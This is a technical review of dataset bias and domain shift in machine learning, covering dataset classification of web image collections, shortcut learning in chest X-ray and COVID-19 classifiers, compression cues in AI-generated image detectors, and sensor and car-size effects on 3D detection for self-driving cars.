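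Liu and He had tried to exclude such technical clues by adding noise, blurring the images or changing their colours, and accuracy stayed at 75% or more. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that these changes remove marks of compression but leave the traces of resizing largely intact. They also point to the network with 7,000 parameters, which beats people by 27 points. A network that small is probably using a clue simpler than the content of the picture.

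They trained three modern networks on 10,000 images per dataset, starting from weights learned on ImageNet, and obtained accuracies of 84% to 87%. They then tested these networks on computer-generated textures with no objects in them. When the textures were 100 pixels across, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 pixels, they assigned 49% to 57% of them to CC. This is good evidence that the networks respond to original image size. But the textures contain hardly any other clues, so the test can't measure how much the networks rely on size when they classify photographs.

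Next, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 × 224, to blur the differences between resizing traces. Accuracy fell substantially, to between 68% and 72%, which is still about twice the level of guessing. They concede that some of the remaining accuracy may come from traces that survived. But shrinking an image also destroys real detail, so some of the drop may be unrelated to resizing traces. Liu and He had reduced images even further, to 64 × 64 pixels, and still got 78.4% with their much larger training set.

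Saleknia and Sabokrou resized each picture to 224 × 224, resized it back to its original dimensions, and took the difference between the result and the original. These "residual images" contain only what the resizing changed. Networks trained on them scored 88% to 89%, higher than networks trained on the pictures themselves.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. A picture smaller than 224 pixels loses little when resized to 224 pixels and back, so its residual should be nearly blank, while a large photograph loses its sharp edges, which then show up in the residual. The subtraction makes the original size much more obvious than it is in a normal input. It also preserves outlines, and Zeng and colleagues reached 73.2% accuracy with outlines alone. The residuals prove that size and outlines are enough to identify a dataset, but a network given ordinary images may use other clues.

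### Does failure to cluster mean equal content?

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose measuring differences in content without training on dataset labels. They take features from DINOv2, a network trained to give similar features to different crops and recolourings of the same picture. An algorithm sorts images from the three web datasets into three clusters by similarity, and they match each cluster to a different dataset in the way that gives the highest accuracy. Only 46.95% of images fell in the cluster matched to their own dataset. The same procedure recovered the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 81.8% accuracy, so the features do capture content. Larger versions of DINOv2 improved the result for CIFAR-10 but not for the web datasets.

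They conclude that the web datasets differ much less in content than dataset classification suggests. But clustering finds the largest differences among images, and these need not be the differences between datasets. Suppose two datasets are each half indoor and half outdoor scenes, and only the first shows people. An algorithm that sorts the images into two clusters may well separate indoor from outdoor scenes. It would then score 50%, although anyone could identify the dataset by checking for people.

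As a control, Saleknia and Sabokrou used a neural network to sharpen and enlarge DataComp images, then tested whether clustering and a linear probe could distinguish the new versions from the originals. Clustering scored 50.01%, the same as guessing, whereas a linear probe on the same features scored 76.61%. They see this as a strength of clustering, because the content was the same in both versions. The result also shows that clustering can miss a difference that is present in the features.

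A linear probe on DINOv2 features identified YFCC, CC and DataComp with 66.9% accuracy. The probe could have used technical traces as well as content, so this figure doesn't measure content alone either. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found such traces in many of the 47 image networks they examined. Linear probes could recover how strongly a picture had been compressed, sharpened or resized. Even with 95% of a photograph hidden, probes could guess the camera's manufacturer better than chance. Processing traces were generally weakest in networks trained without labels or captions, which supports the choice of DINOv2 but doesn't mean its features are free of them.

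The objection has more trouble explaining results from captions, because captions contain no pixels. A classifier given only a one-sentence description of each image scored 63.8%. Zeng and colleagues also generated new pictures from those sentences, using the same generator for all three datasets. A classifier scored 58.1% on these pictures, which could not have kept any resizing traces from the originals. A captioning network might describe a blurry thumbnail more vaguely than a sharp photograph, so the captions could carry a little information about image size, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole result.

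Saleknia and Sabokrou also found differences in content among the correctly clustered images. CC's mostly showed people and indoor scenes, DataComp's were commercial pictures, and YFCC's showed landscapes and streets, much as Zeng and colleagues had found. The datasets therefore differ in both content and resolution, and the 84.7% figure doesn't measure either one separately. Differences in resolution are also a form of dataset bias, but collecting more varied scenes would not correct them.

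### What an accuracy implies

A classifier's accuracy puts a minimum on how different two datasets are. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probability densities of an image x in each dataset, and suppose that a test image is equally likely to come from either. The best possible classifier always picks the dataset with the higher density at x. Its accuracy is

½ ∫ max(p, q) dx = ½ ∫ ½ (p + q + |p − q|) dx = (1 + TV) / 2

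where TV = ½ ∫ |p − q| dx is the total variation distance. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two datasets give to any one set of images.

No trained classifier can beat the best possible one, so an accuracy of *a* on new images implies that TV is at least 2*a* − 1, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 90% implies a TV of at least 0.8, and the 81.8% for ImageNet and ImageNetV2 implies at least 0.64.

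If a classifier tells three equally sampled datasets apart with accuracy a, the average total variation distance between pairs of datasets is at least (3a − 1) / 2. At any point, the highest of the three densities is at most the first density plus any amounts by which the other two exceed it. Integrating this and averaging over the three choices of first dataset gives the bound. For YFCC, CC and DataComp, an accuracy of 84.7% implies an average distance of at least 0.77.

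Processing all images in the same way cannot increase the total variation distance. The caption classifier's accuracy of 63.8% implies that this distance is at least 0.46 for the captions, and therefore also for the images.

There is no corresponding maximum, because a classifier that scores at chance may be too weak to find the difference. This is another reason poor clustering can't show that two datasets have the same content.

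### Why separable datasets need not harm transfer

Total variation distance does not depend on whether a difference matters for the task. Suppose two photo agencies sample pictures of cats and dogs at random from the same pool, and the second prints a small watermark in the corner of every picture. A dataset classifier can reach 100% accuracy, so the distance is 1. But an animal classifier that ignores the corner is equally accurate on both agencies' pictures.

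The watermark harms classification when it correlates with the label. If the source agency marks only its dogs, a classifier can learn that a watermark means "dog" and then misclassify cats from an agency that marks everything. Ramos and colleagues found that traces of processing could likewise improve or worsen real networks' predictions of an image's class, depending on how closely the traces were associated with the classes.

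A well-known bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues separates the quantities involved. For a classifier h that chooses between two classes and belongs to a family of classifiers H,

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- e_T(h) is the error on the target dataset, which the developer wants to know.
- e_S(h) is the error on the source dataset, which an ordinary test set estimates.
- ½ d(S, T) compares the images. Take two classifiers from H and find how often they disagree on source images and how often on target images. This term is the largest gap between those two rates over all possible pairs of classifiers. It requires no labels and is never larger than the total variation distance.
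- λ is the lowest total error, on source plus target, that any single classifier in H can achieve. Estimating it requires labelled target data.

If every classifier in H ignores the corner of the picture, then ½ d(S, T) is 0 for the two agencies, and the bound correctly shows that the watermark is harmless. But a modern network can detect a watermark, and once H includes classifiers that do, the term rises to 1. The upper bound on the error is then 100% or more, which gives no information about the actual error.

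The bound gives only an upper limit on the target error. With a source error of 5%, a distance term of 0.8 and a λ of 2%, that limit is 87%, but the actual target error could still be 5%. When a network can tell the datasets apart with high accuracy, the bound therefore no longer guarantees good transfer, but transfer may still be good.

Low accuracy is no guarantee either, because λ can still be large. In the earlier example where only the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, the pictures are identical, but any classifier's error rates on the two datasets add up to 100%, so λ is 1.

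### Does separability predict transfer loss in practice?

Datasets that are easier to tell apart might usually transfer worse, even if this isn't guaranteed. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) tested this on seven collections of conversations between people and chatbots. A linear probe given only the users' messages identified the right collection 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Matching pairs of collections on topic, purpose and length lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points.

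They then trained language models to imitate the users in each collection and tested every model on all seven. Their measure of transfer loss is a column drop, averaged over both directions. Write L(A → B) for the average loss per token (a word or part of a word) when a model trained on A predicts the users' messages in B:

gap = ½ [L(A → B) − L(B → B) + L(B → A) − L(A → A)]

Across the 21 pairs of collections, this gap rose with the accuracy of dataset classification, with a correlation of 0.80 for one type of language model and 0.86 for another. Two releases of the same collection were the hardest pair to tell apart, at 63% accuracy, and had the smallest gap.

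Six of the 21 pairs include one unusual collection, which paid workers wrote under instructions. Classifiers separated it from the others at least 95% of the time, and its gaps were among the largest, so it probably strengthens the correlation. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values, were somewhat lower at 0.72 and 0.81.

There is also reason to expect a closer link for these models than for object detectors, because a model that imitates users has to predict their words, whereas an animal classifier never has to predict the watermark. A model trained elsewhere will therefore predict badly any habit of wording that identifies a collection. If a model had learned its source distribution perfectly, its extra loss on whole texts from the target would be at least 2 · TV², by Pinsker's inequality.

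Liu and He's results allow a rough check on images. Because their datasets share no labels, Liu and He measured transfer with a task in which a network must match two altered versions of the same picture. On every dataset, the network trained on that dataset had the lowest loss. Averaged over both directions of transfer, the gap in loss was 0.02 between DataComp and LAION, but 0.78 between YFCC and LAION.

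Liu and He did not compare these gaps with their classification results, but their published figures make the comparison possible. Across the 20 sets of three datasets, the correlation between classification accuracy and the average gap is 0.44. Without the set of CC, DataComp and LAION, it falls to 0.17. The set of YFCC, CC and ImageNet was the easiest to classify, at 92.7% accuracy, but its average gap of 0.28 is below the mean of 0.34.

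That is weak support at best, although the comparison is crude because accuracy over three datasets mixes pairs that are easy to tell apart with pairs that are hard. YFCC, DataComp and LAION, for instance, have a large average gap of 0.49 but an accuracy of only 72.1%, because DataComp and LAION are almost interchangeable while YFCC is far from both. A better test would train a separate classifier for each pair of datasets and compare its accuracy with the column drops on a labelled task they share, such as detecting cars.

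## How can one find the shortcuts a model has learned?

A clue to an image's origin, such as a photo agency's watermark, becomes a shortcut only if it correlates with the label in the training data and the model relies on it. Some detection methods test only for the correlation, while others test whether the model relies on the clue.

### How training produces a shortcut

Training adjusts a classifier step by step to reduce its loss, usually −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. Each example shifts the classifier's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the example has less effect as the classifier assigns more probability to its correct label.

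Suppose a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray agrees with the diagnosis in 95 of 100 training images. The marker is easier to learn than a faint shadow on a lung, so the probability p that the network assigns to the correct diagnosis soon reaches, say, 0.99 for those 95 images. Each of them then has a fiftieth of the influence on training that it had at p = 0.5. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains that by this point little is left to make the network learn the features that matter, and it goes on to overfit the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

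A model that relies on a shortcut can still score well overall on a random test set, because its errors are concentrated in a minority of cases. Li and colleagues trained a standard network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of portraits that contains very few blond men. The network was right 92.4% of the time overall, but only 50.5% of the time in the group where it did worst.

They also trained generative classifiers, which learn what whole images of each class look like and then choose the class that best fits a new image. Such a model has to learn other features of the image as well as the marker. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 69.4%, which supports the explanation, although the two kinds of classifier also used different network designs.

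### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network separately on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

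Each score is an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

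The column drop is 0.107 from NIH to Mount Sinai and 0.033 from Mount Sinai to NIH. The scores for Indiana are imprecise because it had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled test images, much higher than on either hospital separately. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images had the label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. (Part of this gap came from labelling, since Mount Sinai's labels counted cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.) A model could therefore do well on the pooled images by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs. Its score would be

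AUC = ½ (1 + a − b)

where a is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and b is the share of the other images that do. Over the whole collection, a is 0.91 and b is 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this trivial model and got 0.861.

To test whether their networks used the hospital in this way, they built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital changed.

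| Pneumonia at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score rose as the imbalance in pneumonia between the hospitals grew, whichever hospital had more. This is strong evidence that the networks used hospital identity. The decline in Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

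A separate network could identify the hospital for over 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps showed that it responded strongly to the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner to mark the patient's left or right side. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, most regions on their own were enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital's identity. The heat maps also come from the network that identified hospitals, so they don't show which cue the pneumonia networks used.

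### Checking the records

The easiest check is to predict the label from metadata alone, such as the hospital, scanner model, file format or image size. If predicting from the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.86, a network's AUC of 0.93 is much less impressive.

Scanner models mattered even within Mount Sinai. A network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. They could have spotted the problem earlier by tabulating diagnoses by scanner model.

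Such a table shows that a shortcut is available, but it doesn't show whether a model uses it. Making the table also requires records that often don't exist. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) reports that most public X-ray datasets do not document how hospitals took the images or how the datasets' makers processed them.

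### Training on images without the evidence

Another approach is to train a classifier on parts of the image that should be uninformative. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes earlier experiments that used only a seemingly blank 20 × 20 pixel patch from the corner of each image. On Yale Faces B, a face recognition dataset, a network identified the person from this patch 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% for guessing. On Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, it identified the right class 30.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

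These results prove that the background contains information about the label, but they don't show how much a network trained on whole images relies on it, because that network can also use the face. Chance accuracy on a corner patch doesn't rule out a shortcut either, since the shortcut may be elsewhere or may even be a property of the object itself, like the size of KITTI's cars.

Many images have no blank area to crop. For these, Erukude and colleagues propose transforming the whole image with Fourier or wavelet transforms, which represent it as patterns of different scales, or with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The transforms affect the visible content differently from the background noise, so changes in accuracy can suggest which of the two a network uses. They are unlikely to separate the two completely. Even shuffling all of an image's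 pixels preserves its colours, which Zeng and colleagues found helped to identify web datasets.

An occlusion test comes closer to measuring reliance, because it covers part of the image and tests a model that is already trained. Haynes used one on COVID-19 classifiers and found that models pretrained on other chest X-rays relied less on the area outside the lungs than models pretrained on ImageNet. They also lost less performance on other datasets.

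### COVID-19 and heat maps

Many early COVID-19 detectors learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal article 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this design by combining 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. They also built a second dataset with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts.

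Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on images from the same dataset. On the other dataset, DeGrave and colleagues measured 0.70 in one direction and 0.76 in the other, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks lost as much. The loss also remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling is unlikely to explain it.

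To find the cues, they drew saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most affect a model's output. For an X-ray x, the importance of pixel i is the average of

(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, with the slope measured at x′ + α(x − x′)

where f is the model's output, x′ is a COVID-negative training image chosen at random and α is a random number between 0 and 1. In other words, the method blends x′ into x, measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way, and multiplies this by how much the pixel changes.

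The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image.

A saliency map shows where a model finds information but not what that information is. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. Both are also visible in the lungs, so a model could be using a shortcut even when the map highlights the lungs. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which the heat maps matched areas that radiologists considered important, yet the experiments still revealed a bias in the database.

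### Editing one feature

A more direct test is to change a suspected cue and leave the rest of the image alone. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left or right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap raised the model's predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient from about one in a million to 50%. The positive patient's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%. Other cues must have been enough for the model to classify that image.

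Any edit might change a network's output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None affected the output for the positive image as much as swapping the marker did, and only four had a greater effect for the negative one. This shows that the model relied on the marker in these two images, but measuring how much of the overall AUC came from markers would require edits across the whole test set.

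They also tried a method that didn't require naming a cue first, training a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and the reverse, then looking at what it changed. The network altered the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but also the markers and the borders. The edited images usually fooled the classifiers. Because the network changed these features together, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the lungs and how much from the markers.

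Planting a shortcut can test a detection method. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues trained models they call shortcut detectives, each meant to respond to only one property of an image. One type of detective scored AUCs of 0.49 to 0.56 on its first test, close to guessing, but separated the classes perfectly once they differed in the planted property. This makes its later findings on real datasets easier to trust, though each detective can detect only the property it learned.

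### Searching for groups with high error

If a shortcut fails for blond men, a separate score for blond men will expose it, provided someone has recorded gender and hair colour. A method called Just Train Twice needs no such records. It trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the examples that had high loss. Li and colleagues tested it without using worst-group scores for tuning, as a developer who does not know the groups would have to. Worst-group accuracy rose only from 32.2% to 32.9% on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, and fell from 50.5% to 42.1% on CelebA.

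Error can also be high because cases are rare, difficult or mislabelled. Rafferty and colleagues found lower performance for minority age and sex groups in chest X-rays, but the two radiologists they asked to check the public labels often disagreed with those labels. To attribute a group's errors to a shortcut, one still has to edit the suspected cue or break its link with the label.

### Chest X-rays since 2025

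Rafferty and colleagues trained seven types of network on each of four large public datasets, three American and one Spanish, and tested them on all four. They used only X-rays taken from back to front, because the direction of view is a known cause of shift. Performance still fell substantially on external data, and a classifier could identify an image's source dataset almost perfectly.

Average precision and F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell the most, but both depend on how common a disease is. Collapsed lung appeared in 10.3% of the selected images from the American dataset CheXpert and 0.2% of those from the Spanish dataset PadChest, so low average precision for a network trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest would not by itself prove that the network had learned a shortcut.

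Models that classify tissue slides show a similar loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a standard network to detect tumours in slides from three hospitals. Its accuracy was 95.2% on new slides from those hospitals and 78.3% on slides from a fourth. Their generative classifier was more accurate on both sets, but its accuracy still fell from 98.3% to 90.8%.

Training methods designed to make models ignore differences between hospitals have not solved the problem either. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud et al., 2021) tested seven of these methods on chest X-rays from four sites. None consistently beat standard training on sites left out of the training data.

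### Detecting generated images or detecting JPEG?

Detectors of AI-generated images are a useful second case because researchers can change an image's format without changing its subject. The GenImage benchmark pairs ImageNet photographs with pictures from eight image generators. Researchers train a detector on pictures from one generator and test it on the others.

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports that the photographs were JPEG files, which lose some detail in compression, while the generated pictures were PNG files, which lose none. Five other datasets had much the same difference. The makers of one had saved JPEG photographs as PNG files, so checking file extensions would have missed the traces of compression.

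When Grommelt and colleagues lightly compressed the generated pictures, the detectors took most of them for photographs, and average accuracy was 53.9%, barely better than guessing. Compression might have erased the generators' traces, so the researchers also compressed real portraits originally in PNG format. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney recognised 80.5% of the portraits as real before compression, 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. These portraits had no generator traces to erase, so the detector must have been treating compression as a sign of a real photograph.

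Image size was another shortcut. Each generator produces pictures of a fixed size, while photographs vary in size. A detector trained on 128 × 128 pictures from the generator BigGAN did well on most photographs but poorly on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The detector may have been using the same traces of resizing that help networks tell web datasets apart.

Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors on photographs and generated pictures with the same compression and similar sizes. Average accuracy across the generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another, even though the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. The team also changed the cropping and balanced the subjects of the images, so compression and size may not account for all of the gain.

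Some scores fell. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong, a generator that makes pictures of the same size, were about 7 points less accurate than before. The shared size had probably inflated the earlier score, even though Wukong was absent from training.

Real and generated images still differ in other ways after their formats and sizes are matched. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION's images, while GenImage's photographs come from ImageNet, so a detector could learn to distinguish the styles of the two collections. Some generators also add a hidden fingerprint to their pictures. *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World* (2024) instead trains a detector on real and fake images as they appear on social networks. *BIAS-ID* (2026) proposes a framework for analysing how image transformations bias these detectors.

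### Why external data are still needed

Most of these methods depend on someone suspecting a particular image corner, group, marker or file property. Saliency maps and generative edits require less guesswork, but a person still has to recognise that what they highlight is medically irrelevant. A test at another hospital can reveal a drop in performance even when nobody has guessed the cause.

Testing on external data can also fail to reveal a shortcut that works in both the original and external datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the direction of an X-ray and the patient's sex at new hospitals, and that both datasets had similar differences in how patients were positioned. Shortcuts may therefore also account for some of the external AUC of 0.70 to 0.76. In an interview with Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study contribute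 both positive and negative cases, so that recognising the hospital no longer reveals the diagnosis.

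## How much of the loss comes from the sensor?

The X-ray machines at different hospitals gave networks a shortcut because some machines scanned more sick patients than others. Changing the sensor can also lower a model's score without any shortcut, because it alters the measurements the model uses to locate objects. This loss depends heavily on the model. In one controlled test, moving the cameras on a simulated car lowered one detector's score by 7% and another's by 78%.

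### How LiDAR records a distant car

A typical LiDAR for driving spins on the roof of a car and fires a stack of laser beams, each at its own fixed vertical angle. A distant object covers a smaller angle than a near one, so fewer beams hit it. For a car of height H at distance Z, seen from about roof height,

number of beams ≈ arctan(H / Z) / angle between neighbouring beams

According to Wang and colleagues, KITTI's 64 beams span 28° and nuScenes's 32 beams span 27°. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are 28 / 63 = 0.44° apart in KITTI and 27 / 31 = 0.87° apart in nuScenes. A car 1.5 m high at 50 m covers arctan(1.5 / 50) = 1.7°, so three or four of KITTI's beams would hit it, compared with about two of nuScenes's. The car would have to be at 25 m for four of nuScenes's beams to hit it.

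These figures are rough, because real units may space their beams unevenly and the range for nuScenes may cover only the part of the scan that the front camera also sees. If the full range is wider, the beams are further apart and fewer than two would hit the car. The number of beams can also overstate how finely a sensor samples the scene. Argoverse, a dataset from Miami and Pittsburgh, was recorded with 64 beams, but they come from two stacked 32-beam units, and many of them nearly coincide.

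Detection scores fall with distance, much as the geometry suggests. For cars within 30 m, PointRCNN scored 88.8 in bird's-eye view when trained and tested on KITTI, and 73.2 when trained and tested on nuScenes. For cars between 30 and 50 m away, the scores were 70.2 and 17.1.

### How focal length changes distance

A single camera doesn't measure distance, so a model has to infer it, for example from how tall a car looks:

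distance = focal length × real height / image height

In an image taken with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, a car 1.5 m high at 50 m is 1,250 × 1.5 / 50 = 37.5 pixels tall. A model trained at a focal length of 1,000 pixels would place this car at 1,000 × 1.5 / 37.5 = 40 m, and it would place every other car 20% too close as well. With a shorter focal length than in training, it would place cars too far away, which is more dangerous because the vehicle may brake too late.

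Real datasets differ by more than this. *MAGneT-3D* (Kotb, Meier and colleagues, 2026) lists front-camera focal lengths of 1,266 pixels for nuScenes, 2,059 for Waymo, 844 for Lyft and 960 for ONCE, a Chinese dataset. If a model learned on nuScenes to judge distance only from a car's height in the image, it would estimate the distance to a car 50 m away as 31 m on Waymo and 75 m on Lyft. Resizing the images changes these errors because it also scales the focal length. Shrinking Waymo's images to the width of nuScenes's would change the 31 m estimate to 37 m.

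The remedy for this error is simple. Dividing both sides of the formula by the focal length leaves real height / image height, which doesn't depend on the camera. Kotb and colleagues trained a network to predict this ratio, then multiplied it by the focal length of whichever camera took the picture. After training on nuScenes, their detector averaged 18.6 on the other three datasets, compared with 14.8 when the network predicted distance directly. (The score, NDS, runs from 0 to 100 and combines average precision with errors in position, size and orientation.)

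The field of view of the training camera can also limit where a detector finds objects. StreamPETR, an existing detector, learns a set of candidate positions in training and starts from that same set for every new image. Kotb and colleagues trained it on nuScenes, where objects span about 75° from left to right, and tested it on ONCE, where they span 92°. Its detections covered only 73°, so it effectively detected nothing at the edges of the image. Their own detector computes candidate positions from each new image, and its detections covered 99°.

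Even with these corrections, the detector trained on nuScenes scored 17.2 on Waymo and 19.5 on Lyft, while versions trained on those datasets scored 39.3 and 34.5. Cameras may account for some of the remaining loss, but the datasets also differ in their streets and labels.

### Was it the laser or the cars?

The same ambiguity affects the 3D score of 11.9 for KITTI → Waymo. Wang and colleagues trained PointRCNN on each of five datasets (KITTI, Argoverse, nuScenes, Lyft and Waymo) and tested each version on all five. Waymo's cars carry five LiDAR units and KITTI's car carried one, so the difference in LiDAR was an obvious possible cause of the loss.

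The difference in car size between datasets suggests that some of the loss does not come from the sensor. The average car box is 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 m in KITTI and 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 m in Waymo. If the average KITTI box fits entirely inside the average Waymo box, their IoU is the ratio of their volumes, 9.6 / 18.1 = 0.53. A detector that found every car but drew boxes of KITTI's average size would therefore fail the 0.7 threshold on a typical Waymo car, however good its laser data.

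Wang and colleagues tried several corrections. The table gives 3D scores on the easiest cases for detectors trained on KITTI and tested on three of the other datasets.

| Tested on | No correction | True sizes substituted | Training cars resized | Ten labelled target scenes | Native model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 65.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes | 13.3 | 33.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
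| Waymo | 11.9 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |

Substituting true sizes is only a diagnostic, because it requires knowing the true size of every car. It also gives the detector information that a native model lacks, which is why the corrected score on Argoverse is higher than the native one. The second column therefore overstates how much of the loss came from the difference in size.

Resizing the training cars is a realistic remedy, since it requires only the average car size in the target region. Wang and colleagues stretched each KITTI car, both its box and the laser points inside it, by the difference between the average car sizes in KITTI and Waymo. Training the detector further on these altered scenes raised its Waymo score by 41.4 points, which closed 56% of the gap to a model trained on Waymo.

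The altered scenes still had KITTI's beam pattern, and the detector had not been trained on data from Waymo's lasers. This is good evidence that more than half of the loss came from differences in car size and would have occurred even with identical sensors. When Wang and colleagues applied the same correction between datasets recorded in the United States, where car sizes are similar, it helped less and sometimes lowered the score.

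Adding the average difference to the detector's output worked badly. The score on Waymo rose only to 16.2, and the score on Argoverse fell from 27.7 to 9.0. The detector already predicts somewhat larger boxes for larger cars, so adding the full difference makes them too large.

Some of the difference in size may come from labelling, since Waymo's broad vehicle class raises the average size of its "cars". But sales figures suggest that most of the difference in length is real. New cars averaged 5.15 m in the United States and 4.40 m in Germany. That difference of 0.75 m is close to the 0.78 m by which cars in the other four datasets were longer, on average, than KITTI's.

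The choice of detector may also have made differences between LiDARs seem less important than they are. PointRCNN resamples its input so that every scene, and every candidate object, has the same number of points, which evens out some of the difference between dense and sparse LiDARs. PIXOR, a second detector in the study, doesn't resample and often lost more across datasets. When Wang and colleagues resampled its input, the version trained on Waymo transferred better.

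They also trained a network to identify the dataset from the laser points on a single car, and it was almost always right. Box dimensions alone mainly distinguished KITTI from the other datasets. The lasers therefore made the datasets easier to tell apart than car size did, but differences in car size reduced detection performance more.

### Sparse data in training and in testing

The version of PointRCNN trained on nuScenes scored higher on some other datasets than on nuScenes itself. With partly hidden cars and distances up to 70 m included, its bird's-eye-view scores were 40.7 on nuScenes, 68.2 on Waymo and 71.4 on Lyft. The gap with Waymo was wider between 30 and 50 m, where the model scored 17.1 on nuScenes and 69.4 on Waymo. The difference probably arises because cars in Waymo have about ten times as many laser points as those in nuScenes. Rain and night scenes are unlikely to explain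 it, since Waymo includes them too.

Wang and colleagues conclude that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training. A detector can learn what a car looks like from the nearby, well-recorded cars in a sparse dataset, but no training can restore the points that a sparse LiDAR misses on a distant car. Sparse training data still lowered the score, since the native model on Waymo scored 87.5 at the same range.

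A sensor can therefore lower a score in two ways. It can be poor, which gives every model less information, including one trained on its data, or it can be unfamiliar, which harms only models trained on data from another sensor. The column drop measures only the second effect, while the row drop combines both.

Even the column drop can't isolate the sensor's effect when two datasets also differ in place and labelling. To separate these causes for KITTI and Waymo, we would need recordings made with Waymo's lasers in Karlsruhe and KITTI's in Phoenix, which neither dataset includes. Several recent studies instead hold some of the other differences constant.

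### The same streets from an SUV and a small car

*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) introduces CamShift, a dataset made in the driving simulator CARLA by recording every scene with two sets of six cameras at once. One set was placed as on an SUV and the other as on a subcompact car, where the cameras were 50 cm lower, 90 cm closer together from front to back and 20 cm closer from side to side. The traffic, weather, labels and camera lenses were identical for both sets.

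Six camera-based detectors were trained on 700 scenes and tested on 150 scenes from other simulated towns. The table gives average precision on the subcompact's images, averaged over seven object classes. For the last column, the detectors were trained on SUV images that a neural network had redrawn from the subcompact's viewpoint.

| Detector | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on redrawn SUV images |
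|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |

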